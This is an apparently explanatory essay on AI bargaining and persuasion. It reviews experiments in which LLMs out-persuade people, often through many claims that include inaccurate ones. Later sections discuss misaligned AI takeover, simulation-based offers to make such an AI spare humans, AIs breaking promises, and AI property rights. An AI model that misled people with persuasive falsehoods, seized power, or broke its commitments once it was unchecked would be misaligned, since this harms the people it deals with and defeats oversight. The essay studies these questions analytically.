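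The LLMs got higher prices and a larger share of the surplus when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only formal offers. A retailer who bears that risk has to work out not only what to pay but also how much to order before knowing how much will sell. Consistent calculation should help more in such a task.

It is less clear why the lack of conversation should matter. Liang and Xu found the same main patterns in bargaining between LLMs when they removed messages and left only formal offers. The effect in Chen and Huang's study may therefore depend on one party being human. Perhaps people defend their interests better when they can explain them, or LLMs concede more to people who argue. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them can only suggest these explanations.

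### Separating knowledge, calculation and the reaction to a machine

An experimenter could isolate people's reaction to a machine by having the same LLM bargain in the same way with two groups, one of which believes the LLM is a person. Any difference in the results would come from that belief. The Osaka experiment did not isolate this reaction, because GPT-5.4 also played differently from a student, and participants had ten rounds to learn how it played.

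*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes holding an AI negotiator's manner constant, such as its warmth or dominance, and varying whether it faces people or other AI systems. This would show whether people and AI systems respond to that manner in the same way. Liang and Xu left people out of their study so that they could attribute differences in outcome to the models. Their results therefore can't show how much an AI system gains from a person's reaction to it.

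Researchers can test the role of calculation by giving some of the people better tools but no new facts. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai's display did this, but it combined a memory aid with an estimate of GPT-4's preferences. A third group given only a list of past offers would show how much of the benefit came from the memory aid. If the list alone let people do as well as the AI system, the system's advantage would have come from keeping track of the terms rather than from understanding the other side.

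To test how an LLM's information affects bargaining, an experimenter has to change only that information and keep the model, its instructions and its label the same. For example, half of the people selling a workshop could bargain with an LLM that has information about the railway, and the other half with the same LLM without that information. None of the experiments with people described here made this comparison. Cosentino and colleagues and Miceli-Barone and colleagues made it, but only with LLMs on both sides.

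The LLMs in those experiments often got worse terms when they had more knowledge, so extra knowledge may not help them against people. It might also change what the LLM writes, and people might react to a more confident tone instead of better offers. Running the experiment both with messages and with formal offers only would help separate the two effects.

*AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Weiguang Deng, 2026) describes a planned field trial, registered in February 2026, of people who use AI to help them bargain. The trial aims to compare the benefit of giving bargainers information with the benefit of replacing their own strategy. Under the plan, 2,000 contacts between buyers and sellers in a second-hand market will be randomly assigned to four conditions. The main outcomes are whether the bargaining succeeds, the final price and the discount from the posted price.

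## Does AI persuasion draw on knowledge of the subject or of the listener?

None of the experiments in which people bargained with an AI system isolated the effect of what the system knew. Experiments on persuasion come closer. Researchers have told LLMs to use more facts, given or withheld information about the listener, and measured how each change affected people's opinions and choices.

Suppose the workshop's buyer uses an LLM to try to convince the owner that her trade is dying. The LLM could draw on knowledge of the subject, such as what has happened to orders and wages at hundreds of similar workshops. It could also draw on knowledge of the listener. If it infers that she dreads running the workshop alone once her foreman retires, it can talk about that instead of citing statistics.

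If AI persuasion draws mostly on knowledge of the subject, an LLM should persuade better when it makes more factual claims, and a profile of the listener should add little. If knowledge of the listener matters most, the profile should help a great deal, and the LLM should do badly when it has no information about what the listener wants. A good test would also give some LLMs the wrong person's profile, since an LLM that persuaded just as well with the wrong profile could not have been relying on it.

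### More claims, more persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 LLMs in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a position on one of 707 political issues, from 0 to 100, before and after talking with an LLM instructed to persuade them. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' later ratings.

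In each conversation, the LLM followed one of eight randomly chosen instructions. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible raised agreement by 8.34 points on average, while an instruction to present facts and evidence raised it by 10.60 points. Two other instructions called for close attention to the listener. In deep canvassing, the persuader first draws out the listener's views, and in moral reframing, the persuader ties the argument to the listener's own values. Both were less persuasive than the plain instruction.

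The researchers then had GPT-4o count the factual claims in more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, and it found 466,769. Models persuaded better under instructions that produced more claims, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. Among models that had been through a developer's full training, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, it explained 75%.

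These figures don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the claims. An LLM that follows an instruction to use evidence may also write more or sound more certain. In one part of the study, the LLM drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For a group of open models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points.

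Larger models, which presumably know more, also persuaded better. Across the study, using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a 1.59-point gain in persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.50 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

### What a profile of the listener adds

Hackenburg and colleagues tested knowledge of the listener in three ways. The simplest gave the LLM the participant's first rating and written reasons for it. The other two added details such as age, education and party, and trained either the LLM or the second model that picked its replies on conversations that included this information. On average, information about the listener added 0.43 points, about as much as one or two extra factual claims. No method added more than 1 point.

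Even LLMs without a profile could learn about their listeners by talking to them. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. The additional facts in the conversation or the chance to respond to objections could explain the difference.

The result also depends on how the LLMs used the profiles, and a more skilled persuader might do more with them. The LLM sellers in the car experiment received their buyers' priorities but got no better terms.

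### Persuasive and inaccurate

If an LLM persuades because it knows the subject well, its claims should mostly be true. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of the LLMs' claims as accurate. But the more persuasive systems tended to be less accurate. The newer of two versions of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. When the newer version was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

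The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction shifted people's views by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They also produced more claims per conversation (22.1 compared with 5.6), and a larger share of those claims were inaccurate (29.7% compared with 16.0%). That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use invented information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across the study, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than conditions with the same total number of claims but fewer false ones.

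An LLM's persuasiveness is therefore poor evidence that it has a richer model of the world. An LLM that only produces plausible figures about the owner's trade might lower her opinion of her prospects as much as one that has a good model of that trade. Accuracy can also improve without a significant gain in persuasiveness. This happened when the researchers trained open models to imitate persuasive conversations, which raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points.

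One experiment suggests that a model's beliefs affect how persuasive it is. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured LLMs' prior views on subjective questions, then had them debate those questions before a judge. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. The paper presents this as preliminary support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But because the questions were subjective, the result concerns consistency with a model's own views, not truth.

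### Against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to compare newer LLMs with skilled people. The researchers recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an LLM. The table gives the effect on agreement in percentage points, compared with a non-political chat.

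| Human persuaders | Their effect | LLMs' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The LLMs still led them by 4.1 points.

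Holding the LLMs to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed did eliminate their 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters. The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while the LLMs without these limits had produced 294 words in less than a second. With the limits, the LLMs made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of how well they felt understood fell by about 7.

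This supports the explanation based on knowledge of the subject, but length and speed changed together, so the test can't separate their effects. Fast text may also give listeners less time to think of objections. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with its share of false claims.

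By the time they tied with the LLM at human speed, the debaters had done about 16 hours of paid research on the issues. An LLM can apparently match an expert's preparation on whatever subject comes up, but in this test its arguments were no more persuasive than the expert's when both had the same space to make them.

Making many claims may also compensate for not knowing the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to make one the listener is receptive to. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of changing the owner's mind, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% with 12 claims and 1 − 0.95³⁷ = 85% with 37. A persuader who knew her well might need only one claim. An LLM that makes 37 claims also has less need to find the best selection of facts, which Wojtowicz argued is hard.

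The human persuaders' reports give little support to the idea that persuasion draws on knowledge of the listener. In 71% of their conversations, they said they relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

In the final experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, but this experiment had no slowed-down version, so it doesn't show whether the number of facts explains Claude's larger effect. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, but this may just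 be because Claude had convinced them.

### Choosing what to leave out

Making every available point works well when none of them can do harm. But if the workshop buyer's LLM mentions the railway, the owner will want more money.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) studied selective disclosure with a benchmark based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. One LLM tries to raise another's support for a claim on a seven-point scale. With Llama-3.1-8B as the listener, DeepSeek-R1 raised support by an average of 0.23 points with a single message and 1.27 over three rounds, compared with 0.06 and 0.62 for GPT-4o. Training a small Llama model with reinforcement learning that rewarded successful persuasion increased its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38.

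The larger models' messages became less alike as the rounds went on. Cheng and You interpret this as a sign that the models were adapting what they disclosed, though it could also mean that they had more arguments to offer. The size of the persuasive effect also depended heavily on which model was listening. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 shifted Mistral-7B's position by 1.48 points, more than six times as much as it shifted Llama's. In a separate check, 45 people read transcripts and generally found Llama's changes of position reasonable, but the benchmark does not measure how well the LLMs persuade people.

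In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) designed MindGames, a game in which a persuader can lose by saying too much. The persuader has to get a listener to choose a particular one of three proposals by revealing true facts about the proposals. There are nine facts, and the listener doesn't know four of them. Two of those four would lead it to choose the persuader's proposal, but all four together would lead it to choose a different one.

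In one example, the listener dislikes fast AI development, likes public trust, and at first prefers proposal C. It switches to A after learning that A would slow development and C would speed it up. If it also learns that B would slow development and increase public trust, it chooses B.

The listener was a computer program that always picked the proposal that best fitted its preferences, given the information it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In some games the persuader could see the listener's information and preferences, and in others it had to ask about them. OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games when it could see them, but did not clearly beat a 10% baseline when it had to ask. People succeeded in 22% of games when they could see them and 29% when they had to ask.

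Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the game with a newer model, o3, and then replaced the program with people. Some of these listeners had preferences assigned to them, and others acted on their own. The table shows how often the listener chose the persuader's proposal:

| Listener | Persuader | Could see what the listener knew and valued | Had to ask |
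|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 22% | 29% |
| Program | o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People with assigned preferences | People | 35% | 34% |
| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 66% | 51% |
| People with their own preferences | People | 54% | 37% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 94% | 43% |

Against the program, o3 was good at choosing facts when it could see the listener's preferences but bad at finding them out. When it had to ask, it averaged 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for people, and revealed 5.3 facts, compared with 2.5. Revealing six facts at random would have worked 7.5% of the time.

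Against people with assigned preferences, o3 asked almost nothing and still succeeded about half the time. People may have volunteered some of what it needed to know. But the program, given the same facts, would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of those games, so choosing the right facts can't explain most of o3's success. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 also persuaded people in ways that would not work on the program, such as changing what they valued.

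Knowing the listener seems to have helped much more in this game than in the political conversations, where it added 0.43 points. With people who acted on their own preferences, o3's success rate rose from 43% to 94% when it could see their survey answers. This comparison rests on only 41 games, and the difference is no longer statistically significant if the researchers include games they had planned to exclude. But the larger effect is plausible, because a persuader needs to know the listener when some facts would help and others would backfire, while a political persuader can usually choose from many facts that all support the same side.

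### Whether more capable systems could be extremely persuasive

Some writers on AI safety expect persuasion by far more capable systems to work differently. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that believing a misaligned system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, will usually be in people's interest. Nearly all their incentives will favor believing it, so the post rejects the comparison to a salesman. On this account, the danger is that people won't notice when the system tells them something wrong, or won't look into it if they do.

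In the discussion, the author adds that the system would not need to be an exceptional persuader, because it would have earned trust by being useful and would control much of what people see by summarising documents and conversations.

A reader's reply to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* compares such systems with human technical advisers, who are often misaligned too, for example when they exaggerate threats from their own field. They are influential, but democracies have survived their influence. The reader asks what catastrophic belief an AI system could instil that human advisers could not. The author has no particular belief in mind and suggests that many smaller decisions could add up, such as distrusting or dismissing certain advisers. The reader answers that this is a temptation to defer to a competent system, which is different from persuasion.

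Current experiments test whether an LLM can change someone's mind in a conversation and, to some extent, whether people notice false claims. They don't test the post's main assumption, that a long record of good advice would make people stop checking. Hackenburg and colleagues had participants discuss an issue with an LLM or a human stranger for a median of 14 minutes. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the LLMs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An adviser that people consulted every day could keep renewing its influence.

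### When the listener has something to sell

The workshop's owner has more to lose than someone giving an opinion on a policy. In the earlier example, keeping the workshop is worth 60 more to her if orders recover than if they don't. If an LLM lowered her estimate of the chance of recovery by 12.9 percentage points, her reservation value would fall by 0.129 × 60 = 7.7 and the even-split price by 3.9. If an elite debater lowered her estimate by 8.3 points, the price would fall by 2.5. These figures only illustrate the possible scale, because the 12.9 and 8.3 points are shifts in agreement with a policy, which is not a probability.

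MindGames provides some evidence about listeners with money at stake. Those with assigned preferences could earn $1 each time they chose the option that was actually best for them. They earned an average bonus of 9 cents, while the human persuaders earned 55 cents. The listeners' choices were almost never worse for them than the program's would have been with the same facts, so bad reasoning doesn't explain their low bonus. They seem to have missed the best option mainly because they never learned the facts that pointed to it. But they were told to listen to the other player for help in choosing, and a seller has good reason to be more suspicious.

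Knowing the buyer's interest may protect the owner less than she would hope. Investors in Barron and Fries's study followed biased advisers even when they knew exactly what the advisers stood to gain. The owner's knowledge of her own business should protect her more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, LLMs outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. She can also phone her customers to check the LLM's claims about them.

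Making many claims is riskier in a sale. An LLM that makes 37 claims about the local economy might mention the railway or prompt the owner to ask about it. To avoid this, it would have to work out what she doesn't know and choose what to leave out, which o3 failed to do against the program.

The owner could also wait before signing. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, only about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If she signs on the day of the conversation, she sells at the price the LLM talked her into, so the buyer has a reason to hurry her.

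## Offers whose force depends on whether the AI can tell real from simulated

The workshop's owner can turn down any offer, because the law stops the buyer from taking the workshop. But if an AI system were bargaining for itself and were strong enough to take whatever it wanted, it would get nearly everything without a deal, and humans would have almost nothing to offer it.

Some writers on AI safety think humans could still have leverage if the AI can't be sure its world is real. This idea goes back to at least 2007. Matolcsi (2024) sets out the argument in detail in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. The post responds to Nate Soares's essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, which denies that simulation arguments can make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) give up resources.

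### A payment from worlds where humans succeed

Matolcsi proposes that if humans build a superintelligence that shares their goals and go on to settle much of the universe, they should run many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. In these simulations, an unaligned AI takes over.

If the AI leaves humans free on Earth and changes its code so it will never harm them, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms the humans or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, it can expect at most a server to run on.

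A real unaligned AI that cannot tell its world from a simulation faces the same choice. If its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it loses one planet by sparing humans in a real world and gains ten by sparing them in a simulated one. Humans therefore benefit from the AI's ignorance, unlike in Schelling's cases, where bargainers benefit from their own.

Despite the title, Matolcsi says the proposal contains no trick. Humans in the worlds where things go well give up planets so that humans in the worlds where things go badly survive. They give up ten planets to save one, which is a poor deal for someone who wants to fill as many planets as possible with happy people. Matolcsi would accept it because he does not want his friends and their children to die.

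### When sparing humans pays

Let *p* be the AI's credence, or degree of belief, that it is in a simulation of this kind. If it spares humans, it receives a reward *r* in a simulation and pays a cost *c* in reality. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount should spare humans if

*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *p*/(1 − *p*) > *c*/*r*.

The left side of the second inequality is the odds of being in a simulation. When the AI gives up one planet for a chance at ten, those odds must exceed 1 to 10.

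An AI that spared Earth may lose more from delay than from giving up the planet itself, because turning the whole Earth into a factory might let it start settling space sooner. Matolcsi cites an estimate by Toby Ord that each year of delay puts one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. If alien civilisations are expanding too, Matolcsi puts the annual loss at up to a hundred-millionth.

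Suppose sparing humans uses 10⁻⁹ of the available resources, which lies between these figures, and the reward is 10⁻⁶. Sparing them is then worthwhile if the odds of being in a simulation exceed 10⁻⁹/10⁻⁶, or 1 to 1,000. If it uses 10⁻⁸, the odds must exceed 1 to 100. An AI could therefore think it very likely that its world is real and still do better by sparing humans.

Running more simulations makes it likelier that the AI is in one, but it doesn't necessarily strengthen the offer. Suppose that for every world where an unaligned AI takes over, there are *h* worlds where humans succeed. In each of these, humans divide a total payment *B* equally among *n* simulated AIs. The odds of being in a simulation are *h* × *n*, and each reward is *B*/*n*, so the condition becomes

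*h* × *n* × *B*/*n* > *c*, or *h* × *B* > *c*.

The number of simulations cancels out of the AI's expected resources. Soares makes the same point in the comments on the post, and Matolcsi accepts it for an AI that maximises those resources. Matolcsi would still run many simulations with small rewards, because they might also sway an AI whose decision depends only on whether it is probably in a simulation.

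The offer's force depends on how much humans would pay and how often they succeed. If *B* is 10⁻⁶ and *c* is 10⁻⁹, they need to succeed only once for every 1,000 takeovers. Soares doubts that they succeed even this often. Someone may give humanity a 20% chance because the outcome is hard to foresee, even though present conditions have nearly settled it. If success now required 75 quantum events to go the right way, each with even odds, humans would succeed in about one world in 4 × 10²². Soares calculates that those who succeeded would then struggle to buy a single star for the humans in other worlds, even if they paid with everything they had.

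Matolcsi replies that the relevant worlds could have split from this one earlier. A human civilisation whose history diverged 200 years ago could make the same offer, and its chance of success might be quite different.

### How a better model of the world can void the offer

So far, the AI has estimated *p* from how many simulations there might be and how likely humans are to succeed. It can also compare its surroundings with what it knows about real worlds.

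Suppose every real world on the verge of powerful AI has ten particular features, but the simulators do not know this and decide whether to include each one by a coin flip. Then only one simulation in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 has all ten. An AI that knows the pattern and sees all ten features divides its odds of being in a simulation by 1,024. If it started at even odds, it ends at 1 to 1,024, just below the 1 to 1,000 it needs to accept the offer.

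An AI that does not know the pattern can't draw this conclusion, because the features seem no more typical of a real world than of a simulated one. The richer world model removes the humans' leverage, and they lose their lives, while the AI saves at most a billionth of the available resources.

Soares argues in the comments that simulators would face this problem on a vast scale. He compares them to someone trying to work out where the particles are in a chamber of gas that was once compressed into one corner. That person can easily invent a plausible arrangement, but almost no invented arrangement could have come from that corner. Similarly, simulators could invent countless plausible worlds that physics would hardly ever produce.

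Matolcsi answers that this weakens the offer only if the AI is better than the simulators at recognising real worlds. The simulators would belong to a later civilisation with its own superintelligences, while the AI would have only just taken over its planet. It might know the strength of gravity and the names of its creators, but not whether such details are more common in reality or in simulations. If humans succeed in half of all worlds and run two simulations in each world where they succeed, Matolcsi thinks the AI should put its chance of being in a simulation at two in three, whatever details it observes.

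The two agreed to bet $100 on the question, but Soares conceded much of it while they were still settling the terms. He accepted that the simulators could wait until a real alien species in their territory was about to launch an unaligned AI, and use that case instead of inventing one. He still thought it would be hard to convince a superintelligence that an invented world was real. Matolcsi wanted invented worlds as well, because an AI that found no friendly aliens within reach might otherwise decide that the offer did not apply to it.

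### Waiting, rival simulators and the promise to pay

An AI that can't recognise a simulation today might be able to once it is more capable. Matolcsi's terms therefore require the AI to commit before it becomes much smarter, and they count testing whether it is in a simulation as a refusal. If *p* is the probability that it is in a simulation, *r* the reward for accepting there, and *c* the value of what it gives up by accepting in reality, an AI that tests first loses *p* × *r* on average and saves (1 − *p*) × *c*. Testing is therefore worthwhile only when refusing would be too. However, the terms can't stop the AI from using knowledge it already has.

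Without such terms, a real AI could spare humans at first and kill them later if it found that nobody would reward it for sparing them. A commenter on Matolcsi's post raises this possibility, and another replies that most of the AI's losses from sparing humans come early, while it is still growing. By the time it could be sure that no reward was coming, it would gain little by killing them.

An unaligned AI that has taken over might also run a huge number of simulations to reassure its younger self that sparing humans earns nothing. These would not change the younger AI's decision if they gave no reward either way, because they would reduce the chance of being in a simulation that rewards sparing humans and the chance of being in reality by the same factor. To change the decision, the AI would have to reward its simulated counterparts for refusing to spare humans. Outweighing an offer that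 is otherwise worth taking would mean spending more than *c* to save only *c*. Matolcsi adds that some humans would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, so an AI that values all planets equally would find it hard to outbid them.

Simulators are harder for an AI to deal with when it doesn't know their aims. Matolcsi admits that an AI might think of so many possible reasons for someone to simulate its world that it would stop trying to please any simulator.

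The AI also has to believe that humans will keep their promise. Wei Dai, another commenter, argues that people today cannot bind their successors, who may think, once the danger is over, that ten planets is too much to give for saving strangers in another world. He compares the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replies that an adult might well honour a childhood promise that cost only a hundred-millionth of his wealth. Wei Dai doubts this, because people who value resources in proportion to their amount would care more about even a tiny share than people do now.

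If the AI believes the promise will be kept with probability *s*, the expected reward falls from *p* × *r* to *p* × *s* × *r*. At *s* = 1/2, the odds of being in a simulation must exceed 2 to 1,000, instead of 1 to 1,000, for the offer to be worth accepting. At *s* = 1/100, they must exceed 1 to 10. Moderate doubt about the promise therefore weakens the offer less than ten well-chosen facts about real worlds do.

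Even a successful offer would not make a takeover safe. Matolcsi notes that an AI might kill very large numbers of people while racing to take control, because winning would matter far more to it than the reward.

### Agreeing while both sides are unsure

Humans could instead seek an agreement before anyone knows who will end up in control. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the research organisation Forethought makes a case for such early deals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything people can.)

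In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would give the winner 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both care about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. Each therefore values the gamble the same as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units, far less than the 5,000 it would get from an equal split.

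The gain from a deal shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer. A side with more than about a 92% chance of winning would rather gamble than accept an equal split, although it might accept a larger share. If it is certain to win, it has no self-interested reason to share anything.

The same reasoning applies to humans and an AI system. Suppose humans value resources as the two countries do, but the AI values them in proportion to their amount. If the AI has an even chance of winning, it expects 5,000.5 units without a deal, so it would accept a deal that leaves humans up to 4,999.5 units.

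| Chance that the AI prevails | Least that humans would accept | Most that the AI would leave them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 4,999.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 999.9 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 100 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

Humans gain from certainty, and the AI can ask for something in return for providing it. A skilled AI negotiator might push them down towards the minimum in the middle column, but at even odds that minimum is still about 90 times what they would accept when the AI has a 99% chance. If they agree early, the AI will also have had less time to understand the situation better than they do.

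The winner might break the agreement, and Forethought acknowledges that a side able to take almost everything would have a strong reason to do so. It suggests that the parties could grow at the same pace, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win by cheating, or have AI systems they design together enforce the agreement. Forethought is on balance optimistic about enforcing a deal between great powers, but warns that one side might secretly build up the technology it needs to break away.

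An AI system's promise is harder to trust. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, considers a young AI that humans could still shut down and that offers them a large share of the universe if they let it become a superintelligence. According to the essay, the AI would probably not value promises for their own sake, and it would have no practical reason to keep this one once humans could no longer punish it. The essay cites the treaties that European colonists made with Native Americans and broke when the tribes could no longer resist.

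Even an AI that could bind itself would have trouble making a deal, because humans can't distinguish a real commitment from a lie, or from a sincere mistake about what the AI will want when it is more capable. The AI could give them tools for inspecting its mind, but they couldn't be sure the tools worked. An AI that would have kept its word therefore loses the deal too, just as owners of good used cars lose sales in Akerlof's market because buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones.

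The essay describes a program called FairBot that cooperates with another program exactly when it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code is different. Two superintelligences might be able to trust each other similarly by reading each other's minds, but humans cannot yet read an AI's mind well enough to take part. Agreeing earlier does not solve this, because humans would still lack a good enough model of their counterparty.

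Under the simulation offer, the humans in the AI's world don't have to verify anything, because the AI spares them to get a reward that other humans have promised. The AI has to trust those other humans to deliver it.

### Property as a substitute for bargaining skill

Property rights could protect humans without any special deal. A person who owns land or shares can refuse every offer and live on the income, no matter how much better the AI understands the world.

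Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, argues for giving AI systems property rights too. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be able to earn wages, own property and make contracts. He argues that they would come to depend on secure property and so have a reason not to rob or kill humans. Salib and Goldstein had argued that AIs would respect human rights because they would want human labour, but Assadi's argument is meant to hold even if humans produce nothing.

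Assadi gives the example of Alaska, whose property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states have enough votes to amend the Constitution and seize that property. One reason they don't is that everyone else would then fear being next and have less reason to work or invest. Assadi says that after the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

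Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objects that this reasoning protects only people who contribute something. AIs that did all the useful work could cut out everyone who did none, and the AIs that were still useful would have nothing to fear. Assadi replies that AIs that are useful now will probably become obsolete. If AIs seize human property because humans are useless, the weakest of them will be in the humans' position once better AIs replace them. They should therefore oppose the seizure while they still have influence.

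If humans owned 2% of all wealth and the AIs seized it and divided it in proportion to what they already had, each AI's wealth would grow by 2/98, or about 2%. An AI that would lose everything if its own property were seized should oppose this if the precedent raises its risk of being next by more than about 2 percentage points. If humans owned 20%, the risk would have to rise by more than 20 points. Property rights therefore protect humans best when they own little, though the damage to investment would give AIs another reason for restraint.

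The argument is weakest for an AI that expects never to become obsolete. Filan suggests that developers might keep upgrading AIs in ways that would not work on humans. Assadi asks why humans could not be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. But an AI confident of remaining the strongest could seize human property without fearing that its own would be seized, unless the other AIs could and would stop it.

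Secure property also does not prevent a bad sale. The workshop's owner could legally have refused 120, but she accepted because she did not know about the railway. Forethought gives the larger example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people knew little about shares and were struggling with very high inflation, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. As a safeguard, Forethought considers limiting how much of their future resources people can sign away early, for instance to 10%. Such a limit would protect people who do not know what they are selling, but only while the stronger party continues to obey the law.
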